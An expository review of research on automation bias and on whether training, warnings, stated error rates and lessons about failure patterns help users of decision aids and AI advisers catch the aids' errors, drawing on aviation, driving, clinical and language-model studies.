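# Training users to recognise the limits of automated decision aids, and who is responsible when they miss a failure

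## How decision aids fail and how users miss the failures

An automated decision aid is a system that alerts a person to a situation, diagnoses it or recommends an action, while the person still makes the decision or has a duty to supervise. Examples include collision warnings in cars, electronic checklists on flight decks and software that suggests diagnoses to doctors. These aids are right most of the time, but all of them are sometimes wrong. Much of the early research on how users handle these errors came from aviation, and later work extended it to medicine, driving and the military. A common response is to train users. Training might help them tell good advice from bad, or it might only make them more suspicious of all advice. Which effect it has matters when judging how much blame a user deserves for missing an error.

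An omission error occurs when a person fails to act on a problem because a decision aid gave no alert. For example, a driver's car has a forward-collision warning that sounds a tone when the gap to the vehicle ahead closes too fast. For two years, the tone has sounded whenever it should. One evening, the sensors do not register a lorry standing at an angle across the lane, so no tone sounds, and the driver, who has glanced down at the navigation screen, looks up too late.

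A commission error occurs when a person follows an aid's recommendation although it is wrong. For example, a diagnostic tool lists pneumonia first for a breathless patient, and the doctor prescribes antibiotics. The patient has a blood clot in the lung, and the chart already records a swollen calf and no fever.

In both cases the evidence that would have exposed the failure was accessible, which researchers treat as part of the definition of automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper that draws on the experimental literature, counts evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise of the role could, with full effort, recognise that it contradicts the aid. The evidence is not accessible to a driver who hits the same lorry in dense fog, or to an analyst whose workload leaves no time to check. A doctor who follows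 a tool because she could lose her licence for departing from it is a different case, because she is protecting herself and may not believe the tool at all.

### Checking, complying and relying

Automation bias is relying on an aid's output, or its silence, instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers described it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental short cut) in a 1998 study of pilots, which Jovchevski and colleagues take as their starting point. Automation bias often occurs together with complacency, which concerns how much a person checks rather than what they base a decision on. Complacency means checking an aid less than its reliability warrants. Someone who looks at a thermostat once a month is not complacent, because thermostats rarely fail and the failures do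 little harm.

The broader term over-reliance covers any case where a user follows an aid when it is wrong. Under-reliance, which is also common, means rejecting or not using an aid when it is right. In experiments on what psychologists call algorithm aversion, people discounted an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when the algorithm clearly outperformed human judgment.

A user can respond wrongly to a warning system in two separate ways. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses that earlier talk of "trust in the alarm" had treated as one. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert comes. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is the tendency to refrain from acting when no alert comes. A rational user would base compliance on the share of alerts that are genuine and reliance on the share of silences that are safe.

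A warning system's silences can be far more reliable than its alerts. In an invented example, a car covers 10,000 stretches of road, ten of which contain a real hazard. The warning sounds for nine of those ten and also for 40 harmless stretches. Only nine of its 49 alerts, about 18%, are genuine, so the driver has reason to look before braking hard. All but one of its 9,951 silences are safe. A driver who relaxes when the system is quiet is therefore right 99.99% of the time, but crashes in the remaining case.

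In practice, compliance and reliance are not fully separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) examined whether false alarms do more damage than misses. The same group's later published results suggest that they do. False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. False alarms seem to make users trust a system less even when it is silent.

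### What happens when the aid is wrong

The best-known demonstration of a commission error comes from a flight simulator. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one during a simulated engine fire. The automated checklist wrongly advised crews to shut down the engine that was not burning, and the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, against 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

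Because 25% of pilots made the error without the automated checklist, the effect of the aid is the fifty-point gap, not the whole 75%. Mosier and colleagues suggested that an automated checklist encourages crews to judge the state of the aircraft from the checklist and discourages them from gathering information from the aircraft itself. That is plausible, but the percentages cannot establish it because they do not distinguish pilots who never looked at the engine instruments from pilots who looked and sided with the checklist.

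A later laboratory experiment recorded what the aid contributed when it was right as well as when it failed. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, the psychologist who led much of this work, describes the experiment, in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended the response. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

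Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Compared with students without the aid, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it did not.

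Working with a partner or having more experience does not reliably protect users from these errors. In a second experiment, Skitka compared students working alone with students working in pairs, where a "co-pilot" shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Mosier's 1998 study found that more experienced professional pilots were more prone to omission errors.

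### Saved effort or excess trust

Psychologists have offered two explanations for automation bias. The first is that people save mental effort by relying on the aid's announcements instead of checking the gauges. Skitka and Mosier took this view in work published in 2000, and they denied that belief in the computer's superior authority explained much of the bias. The second explanation is that users do hold this belief and trust the aid more than its performance warrants. In a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and co-workers, for instance, most participants expected an automated aid to far outperform a human aid before they had seen either at work.

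These accounts make different predictions about users who do check the evidence. If users rely on the aid to save effort, they should reject its advice once they see evidence against it, but if they trust it too much, they may follow it anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to distinguish weak automation bias, which is following the aid without checking, from strong automation bias, which is following it after attending to evidence against it. They attach a different moral failing to each.

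Skitka's first experiment gives some support to both sides, though I read it as favouring saved effort on balance.

On average, the students thought the aid caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, so overestimating its accuracy cannot explain why they followed it. Even with an aid they believed was 81% accurate, they should have followed the gauge, which was always right, whenever the two disagreed. That they followed the aid instead suggests that many of them never consulted the gauge. But students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44, though one summary sentence in the study's report states the reverse). Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more (0.66).

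The evidence for strong automation bias is more recent. Rosbach and co-workers (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a contradicting one from the system. This made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29. Klingbeil and co-workers (2024) used a game in which players decide whether to cooperate with a stranger whose record they have seen. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to defect, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

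A sceptic may object that it is rational to defer to a good system when unsure, and that the pathology experiment did not control for the experts' confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it does not match the system's actual performance, however confident the user is. This is sound as a definition, but it means that judging whether trust was excessive requires the whole record of outcomes. If following an aid prevented more errors than it caused, it is not obvious that the user trusted it too much.

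Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on both subjects and proposed that attention links them. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the user's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. In their model, roughly, the aid's record, the user's disposition and the load of other work together shape how much attention the user gives to the raw evidence. A user who pays less attention may not look at a gauge, or may look at it without taking in what it shows. Because the aid is usually right, the lapse usually does no harm, and a long run of harmless lapses makes another more likely. Noticing a failure makes another lapse less likely. In this account, trust is one of the things that draws attention away from the raw evidence, and saved effort is what the user gains.

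The account also explains how someone can look directly at evidence that contradicts the aid and still follow the aid, without deciding that it is more likely to be right. It has more difficulty explaining errors in single tasks. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in work such as reading heart traces, where nothing else competed for attention. Automation bias therefore doesn't require divided attention, though people can pay too little attention to a task even when they have nothing else to attend to. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, so anyone arguing for training has to address that conclusion.

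### Telling errors apart, or just doubting more

A user who overrides more wrong outputs after training may have become better at spotting them, or may have begun to override more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to separate the ability to perceive something from the readiness to report it, keeps the two apart. It needs two rates. H is the share of the aid's wrong outputs that the user overrides, and F is the share of its right outputs that the user overrides. Then

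d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In this model, every output seems more or less suspicious to the user, with one bell curve of suspicion for wrong outputs and another for correct ones. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the curves overlap, and the user overrides any output that seems more suspicious than some threshold. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the curves and measures how well the user tells the aid's errors from its correct outputs. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold and measures the user's general readiness to override. It is zero when the threshold is midway between the curves, and a high positive value means the user is reluctant to override.

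Suppose an aid errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, and overriding it always corrects a wrong output or makes a right one wrong. The table shows one user's performance before training and after two kinds of improvement.

| | H | F | d' | c | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 40 | 9.5 | about 50 |
| More suspicion | 58% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 21 | 95 | about 116 |
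| Better discrimination | 58% | 1% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 21 | 9.5 | about 31 |

Before training, the user corrects ten of the aid's 50 errors but introduces nearly as many, so about 50 remain, as many as if nobody supervised the aid. Training that only makes the user more suspicious raises the share of errors caught from 20% to 58%, but it more than doubles the number of errors left, because the user catches 19 more errors and wrongly changes 95 of the 950 correct outputs. If training instead makes the user better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, the user catches just as many errors and about 31 remain. An experiment that tested users only on the aid's failures would show the same improvement for both kinds of training.

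The example also shows the limit of what a change of attitude can achieve. If d' stays at 1.5, errors are this rare and both kinds of mistake count equally, even the best threshold leaves about 48 errors, so nearly all the possible improvement must come from better discrimination.

The verdict would change if one kind of error did enough more harm than the other. Missing a lorry may kill someone, which is far worse than braking needlessly. In the example, the suspicious user does better than the untrained one once following a wrong output does more than 4.5 times as much harm as overriding a right one, because the suspicious user makes 19 fewer errors of the first kind and 85.5 more of the second. The ratio is plausibly higher than that in many safety settings. Better discrimination does at least as well as the other two rows at any ratio above zero. The assumption that an override always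 reverses the outcome is also generous, because a doctor who rightly rejects one diagnosis can still choose another wrong one.

### Rare failures and the supervising driver

As an aid improves, its remaining failures become harder to catch. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, the untrained user in the example would spoil about 50 correct outputs for every error corrected. Almost every check confirms that the aid was right, so checking starts to seem pointless, and the user gets hardly any practice at recognising failures. People are also poor at watching for very rare events over long periods.

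Partial driving automation requires ordinary motorists to catch failures that the system may not detect. At Level 2 on the scale maintained by SAE International, an engineering body, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise throughout. The driver has to watch the road, judge whether the car is responding properly, and intervene without waiting for an alert, because the system cannot warn about an obstacle it has not registered. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts deaths among the harms that automation bias has already caused. To take back control (a takeover), the driver must notice the problem, understand it and act, and at 110 kilometres an hour the car travels about 30 metres for every second this takes.

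## Telling users that the aid can be wrong

The simplest way to prepare users for an aid's errors is to tell them that it makes some. A designer can also state how often the aid errs, explain why, or describe the kinds of case in which it goes wrong. Only a description of the cases gives the user a direct reason to doubt one output more than another. A general warning or an error rate applies equally to right and wrong outputs, so it can directly change only the user's readiness to override (c). If it also makes the user better at spotting errors (d'), it must do so indirectly, most plausibly by getting the user to look harder at the evidence.

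### A general warning

Skitka's first experiment showed that knowing an aid is fallible is not enough to stop people from following it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether an explicit message just before the task works better. Two of their three experiments tested a general warning, and the other tested a stated error rate.

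All three used the same task. Participants played clinicians looking for a fictitious disease in images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples, with a simulated AI's recommendation shown above each one. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on ten, and all ten had the same proportion of dark to light cells. In the second phase, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias, meaning that they kept misclassifying the same kind of sample.

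Vicente and Matute recruited 198 adults online for their second experiment. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read a warning that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The third experiment, with 243 adults, repeated this and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong. It also includes the first experiment, on error rates. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equal-sized subgroups.

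| Experiment and group | First phase (AI on) | Second phase (AI off) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The same warning cut these errors by almost half in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Nothing in the design obviously explains the difference. When the two experiments are pooled, the error rate is about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning probably helps, but only slightly and unreliably.

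In the third experiment, warned users also did much worse than people who had no aid. The published rates imply that, over all 60 samples, warned users made about 3.8 errors, unwarned users 3.9 and people working alone 1.9. The AI did help with one kind of sample, the mirror image of the kind it got wrong. People working alone misclassified 13% of these, compared with 5% or less in the groups with the AI. But overall the AI was right 83% of the time, while people without it were right about 97% of the time. Vicente and Matute accept that the task was easy, but point out that organisations also introduce such systems to save time or staff, even where people do the job better.

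In the third experiment, the bias persisted after the AI was turned off. People who had used it without a warning then misclassified 24% of the critical samples, four times the rate of people who had never used it. Warned users misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from the rate of people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected them. But the warned users' rate was not significantly different from the unwarned users' rate either, so it is unclear how much the warning helped. The second experiment is better evidence of protection, because warned users made fewer errors across both phases.

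The second phase also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI tended to classify these in the direction of its bias more than people who had not. The messages in the first two experiments did not significantly change that tendency.

In the second experiment, warned users caught more of the AI's errors and made no more mistakes on the samples where it was right. Taken at face value, this means they discriminated better between its right and wrong answers (a higher d') and did not just follow it less. But the warning did not tell them which samples to doubt. When it worked, it did so because suspicious participants could see the right answer by looking at the cells again. In a task like this, general suspicion can improve discrimination with almost no extra effort. A doctor who cannot resolve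 her doubts about a diagnosis by looking again is in a different position, and these experiments cannot show what a warning would do for her.

### Stating how often the aid errs

In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute divided 175 students into three groups. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third read neither statement. Both statements imply an error rate of 20%, rounded up from the true 16.7%.

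With the AI on, the "20% wrong" group misclassified 13% of the critical samples, the "80% correct" group 20% and the uninformed group 29%. Errors on the other samples hardly differed between groups. Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should stress the error rate rather than the accuracy. The averages fit this advice, but the two framings did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" and uninformed groups, in the second half of the aided phase. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving people a figure than for presenting it as an error rate.

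Earlier work on framing is also mixed. Lacson and co-workers (2005) had people look for a signal letter among other letters with the help of a diagnostic aid. Vicente and Matute report that people used the aid differently depending on whether it was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song later compared the same two descriptions in the Desert Survival Problem, an exercise in ranking survival items. People trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its suggestions when given either description than when given no information, and the wording made no difference.

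More surprisingly, the students who had read nothing estimated the error rate at 22% on average, closer to the truth than the "20% wrong" group (27%) or the "80% correct" group (35%). Yet they followed the AI's wrong advice most often. In the third experiment, too, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors, and they estimated the rate at about 20%, whether or not they had been warned. People can evidently know how often an aid fails and still not act on that knowledge in a particular case.

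A warning can also do harm when it is unwarranted. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and co-workers in which an explicit warning about bias accompanied a fair model. Participants trusted the model less, even though they could see its performance. This is what one would expect if a warning mainly changes how willing people are to follow the aid.

### Explaining why the aid errs

Explaining why an aid makes errors can lead users to rely on it more. After their 2002 experiment, Dzindolet and co-workers ran three more studies, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with advice from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.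 Students who received the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more.

Explaining why a reliable aid makes errors is useful because users then see an error as a known weakness rather than a sign that the whole system is broken. But the explanation helped by raising trust in general, and more reliance is an improvement only if the aid is good enough to justify it. Learning about an aid's weaknesses also doesn't always make people more critical. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Vered and co-workers in which participants learned about an AI's limitations and sources of error, and knew that they could contradict it, but still followed its incorrect recommendations.

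Many current systems instead explain each recommendation, for example by showing which features of the case led to it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on AI advice based on more than one kind of input. Some participants saw only the overall recommendation. Others also saw separate advice for each kind of input, an explanation, or both. Participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with the overall recommendation alone and in 66.9% with both additions.

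*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that the groups differed in how often they followed the AI, but not in how well they told good advice from bad. Overall, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. If the four groups were about equal in size, the published figures imply that participants overrode roughly 39% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice, a d' of only about 0.3. Because they were so poor at spotting errors and the AI was right about three times out of four, almost anything that made them follow it more would have raised their score.

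### Looking for errors by hand

Users might learn more from examining the AI's mistakes than from reading about them. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), a study from Delft University of Technology, tried this by having people debug an AI system. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice with the words that had most influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on eight reviews out of ten.

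Between two batches of ten reviews, about three-quarters of the participants went through a debugging phase. For each of eight reviews, they corrected highlights that seemed wrong, marked whether the AI's advice was correct, and then got feedback. The rest did the same reviews as ordinary tasks. The researchers hoped debugging would teach people that neither the advice nor the explanation is always reliable, and so help them judge when to rely on the AI.

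The debugging did not improve participants' accuracy, which fell from an average of 67% to 63%. When their first answer differed from the AI's advice and the AI was right, participants switched to its answer 38% of the time before debugging and 30% afterwards. When the answers differed and the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 64% of the time before debugging and 61% afterwards. They rejected more good advice without getting better at rejecting bad advice. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but the overall changes in reliance were not. The session took 51 minutes on average, and participants who did no debugging did not differ significantly from the others, so tiredness may account for part of the decline.

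The design of the debugging phase probably made things worse, because it showed more of the AI's failures to participants who already underestimated its accuracy. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging cases, compared with a fifth of the ordinary ones. He and colleagues chose the higher error rate deliberately, to encourage a critical attitude without giving away the AI's real accuracy. But after the first batch, participants guessed on average that the AI had been right on 5.8 reviews out of ten, when it had been right on eight.

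A general reluctance to follow the AI improves accuracy when the user is more accurate than the AI and reduces it when the AI is more accurate, as the signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also implies. People were more accurate than the AI in the tissue task but less accurate in the review task. Telling users to be more careful could therefore help in one workplace and do harm in another, even if it changed their behaviour in the same way.

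### Lessons on where the aid errs

To avoid this problem, a lesson has to tell users which outputs to doubt. One way to write such a lesson is to look for patterns in the model's mistakes. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) started from the idea that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones, so a few well-chosen examples could correct how much they rely on the AI in many other cases. They simulated an AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages perfectly on some topics and always wrongly on others. Fifty online workers studied nine examples and wrote down a lesson after each. In the test, they either answered each question themselves or handed it to the AI without seeing its answer.

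Only 25 of the 50 taught users drew the right lessons. Some wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when its strength was questions about musicians. The researchers scored answers out of 100 for how closely they matched the correct wording. When taught users answered for themselves, they scored 67.6, against 57.6 for users without lessons. When they left the question to the AI, they scored 50.7, against 57.8. They had learned when to trust themselves but not when to trust the AI, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving overall scores of 58.2 with lessons and 57.6 without. The comparison put the lessons at a disadvantage, because users without them could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

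The 25 who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 overall and the other 25 scored 53.5. The lessons may not explain this gap, since people who write accurate lessons may simply be more careful readers. On topics that none of the nine examples covered, taught users did no better overall than untaught users, though there were few such questions.

Half of the participants had failed to work out the pattern from examples, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, set out to find the patterns automatically and describe them in words. They first recorded how people performed the task before any teaching, some alone and others with the AI. These records show, for each case, how well people do by themselves, whether they tend to use the AI's answer, and whether that answer is right. A computer then represents each case as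 a point in a mathematical space where similar cases lie close together.

The next step is to search this space for regions in which people's habits lead them astray. A region is a centre and a distance around it, together with a single instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". The algorithm looks for the region with the largest gain:

G = Σ (loss under the user's existing habit − loss under the region's instruction)

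The sum covers every case in the region, and in the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Suppose a region contains 200 night-time pictures, and people normally ignore the AI on them and get 50 wrong, while the AI gets 20 wrong. Telling people to use the AI there has a gain of 30. The algorithm also sets a minimum and maximum size for regions, and it favours those where the same instruction suits most cases. It finds regions one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account.

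Measuring how much users would gain from a lesson is more useful here than listing the AI's failures. A type of case where the AI often errs is not worth teaching if people err even more often on it, or if they already ignore the AI there.

A language model then describes the region in a sentence that distinguishes 15 cases inside it from five outside. The algorithm finds the outside case that fits the sentence best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model uses both to revise the sentence. In one example, the region consisted of empty motorways at night. The first description mentioned the motorway, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars, because image captions seldom mention what is missing. Comparison with a busy city street at night led the model to specify an uncongested motorway in the final description.

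The last step is to teach the users. They first read a card that gives the average accuracy of people and of the AI, and the AI's accuracy on a few broad categories. Each lesson then starts with a case from one region. The user sees the AI's answer, makes a decision, and learns whether each was right. After this feedback, the user sees a description of the region, the instruction, how well people and the AI have done there, and a gallery of further cases. At the end, users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

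Mozannar and colleagues tested such lessons on two tasks, with 50 people in each group. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads. Those who had the AI but no lessons were right 77.2% of the time, and those who also had lessons were right 82.6% of the time. The group with lessons also pressed the button for using the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%.

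Greater use of the AI cannot alone explain this gain. The AI was right 79.0% of the time without people and people were right 78.5% of the time without the AI, so choosing between them at random would give about 79%. Taught users did better than that, which suggests that they used the AI in the right places. They may also have become better at spotting traffic lights, since the lessons gave them practice with feedback. Another group, which practised on cases from regions found by a different method and saw no descriptions, reached 80.4%. That is not significantly better than no lessons, but it is close enough to 82.6% that practice could account for a fair part of the improvement.

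In the second task, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with help from the language model GPT-3.5. The lessons did not improve accuracy, which was 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them. The researchers suggest that the model's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, so users already had a warning. They also point to the gap in accuracy between the model (72.9%) and people working alone (52.8%). With a gap that wide, there are few subjects in which users would do better by ignoring the model.

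If users have trouble remembering lessons, designers could show them the relevant description at the moment of decision. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with a simulated AI that they described as 90% accurate. It was right on 95% of ordinary cases but on only 40% and 20% of two special kinds. One group saw a note whenever such a case came up, for example that the model was 20% accurate for this type. In a bird-identification task, people with only the AI's answers did worse on certain woodpeckers than people with no AI, and the notes removed that loss. In a task on fake hotel reviews, people with notes were more accurate than people with no AI, but the gain came from ordinary reviews, on which they followed the AI. They did no better on the reviews that carried a note. In a third task, on satellite images,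 neither the AI nor the notes changed overall accuracy. The notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the AI alone in any of the three tasks.

### Why lessons about language models failed

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) later investigated whether the null result on MMLU arose because the patterns were missing, the descriptions were poor, or the measure of success was wrong.

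They used two measures to decide whether a pattern was worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group of questions. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones, and they set the threshold at 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. For GPT-3.5, every subject in MMLU's mathematics questions passed the threshold. Two subjects in the health questions also passed, and together they accounted for 36.7% of the errors there.

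The descriptions were a weak point. A second language model rated how well each method recovered the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method of Mozannar and colleagues scored 3.25 at best, a level at which descriptions often leave out something important. A simpler method, giving a language model all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common, scored close to 4 in the best cases.

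Stringham and colleagues also objected to judging lessons by the joint accuracy of the person and the AI, because a user may recognise that the model will probably fail on a question but have no better answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition that requires users both to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Joint accuracy could not separate these two abilities, so Stringham and colleagues repeated the lessons from 2023 but asked people whether they would use the AI for each question. Twenty people answered for 20 questions, studied the descriptions, and answered again for the same 20. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large.

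This is the most direct evidence that such lessons teach users to tell when the aid is wrong, but it is weak. The study had no comparison group without lessons. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a pilot in which only two of six online workers seemed to understand the task. The improvement was also very uneven. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. It also fell in two other subject areas. Users had apparently matched these questions to descriptions that did not clearly fit.

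Some of the improvement may not have come from the patterns. Accuracy also rose from zero to 63% on questions that matched none of the descriptions, where a lesson about particular weaknesses could hardly have helped directly. More likely, users became more or less willing to use the model in general, and this happened to suit those questions.

Better models also have fewer failure patterns to teach users. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require, GPT-3.5 had five groups above the threshold, together containing 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model but also now an old one, had one such group, containing 11.2% of its errors. Sorting the problems differently might reveal other patterns, but with this sorting, even a user who learned and applied the lesson perfectly would have no warning about the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

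## Letting users meet failures during training

Reading about an aid's errors is different from having the aid fail in the middle of a job. A simulator can give trainees that experience without putting anyone at risk. In a series of experiments, the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and co-workers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether this experience helps, using versions of the same simulated spacecraft.

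### The simulated life-support system

The simulation, AutoCAMS, models the equipment that keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. Five subsystems regulate oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions, normally without human help. Occasionally a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor gives false readings. The operator must then find the cause, order the right repair from a menu, and control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute the repair takes. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the fault remains.

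The operator has an automated aid that raises an alarm when it detects a fault and displays a diagnosis with a list of steps to take. The operator may commit an omission error if the aid misses a fault, or a commission error if it names the wrong cause. In both cases, the operator can find out what is actually wrong from tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes.

Each of these readings stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then it appears for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers can measure checking directly instead of asking people how careful they were. Clicks per minute just before a fault show how closely the operator watches when there is no alarm. After an alarm, the operator needs certain readings to verify the diagnosis, and the researchers count how many of them the operator opens before ordering a repair. Meanwhile the operator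 has to write down a reading every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, so checking always competes with other work.

The second measure counts every skipped reading as complacency, even though someone may skip a reading because they sensibly judge that the aid is nearly always right. But the researchers had told everyone to cross-check the aid, so people who skipped readings were at least not following instructions. A click also doesn't show that someone took in the reading they opened.

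### Practising one kind of failure

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey summarise the first experiment in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. All 24 people who used the aid learned that it might fail, but only some encountered false diagnoses during training. In the test, those who had encountered them verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

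Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, in which some trainees met faults that the aid missed. Twenty-four engineering students took part in two four-hour sessions, and the researchers excluded one student for not following the procedure. On the first day the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. On the second they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students and missed two for the other half. To make sure that these students noticed the misses, the researchers had everyone record each fault and gave feedback after every 20 minutes of practice.

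The test, held the same day, lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. At the first miss, 80% of the students who had received only a warning failed to react before a reading left its target range, compared with 18.2% of those who had met misses in training. The students who had met misses had also watched more closely during the earlier quiet periods, making about 19 clicks per minute, compared with 14 for the other group.

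These percentages come from very small groups. They are consistent with eight of ten warned students missing the fault, compared with two of eleven in the other group. The warned group should have had twelve members, so the figures seem to exclude two. Even if both of them noticed the fault, eight of twelve warned students would have missed it, which is still a far higher proportion than two of eleven. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

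At the second miss, 22.2% of the warned students and again 18.2% of the practised ones failed to react. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had from two misses in training. The lesson therefore seems easy to learn, but it is best taught in a simulator, because in real work the first miss could cause an accident.

Practice with misses did not help students catch the false diagnosis on the last fault. About 74% of students accepted it and ordered the wrong repair, with nearly the same proportion in each group. Both groups had also opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses on the first nine faults. But how much each student checked did matter. Students who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on those earlier faults, compared with 49% for students who accepted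 it.

In both experiments, practice made people more careful about the function that had failed in training but did not change how they treated the other function. Bahner and colleagues see this as a limitation but also a good sign, because a user who distrusts only the unreliable part of a system is judging it correctly. They also conclude that omission and commission errors are independent, because students who made one were no more likely to make the other. This evidence is weak, since a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed among 23 students.

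Training should therefore include failures of every function. This is feasible for an aid with two functions and a known list of faults, but much harder for a system that can fail in ways nobody has listed. The experiments give no reason to expect practice with known failures to help with such a system. Operators will still need simulator training with suitable automation and equipment failures when AI enters the workplace, as van Paassen (2024) argues.

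### How good and bad experience add up

Most users meet an aid's failures at work, scattered among many correct outputs. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey set out to measure how experiences of correct outputs and failures combine. They expected two feedback loops, one in which correct advice raises trust and gradually reduces checking, and another in which a failure lowers trust and increases checking. They expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a success.

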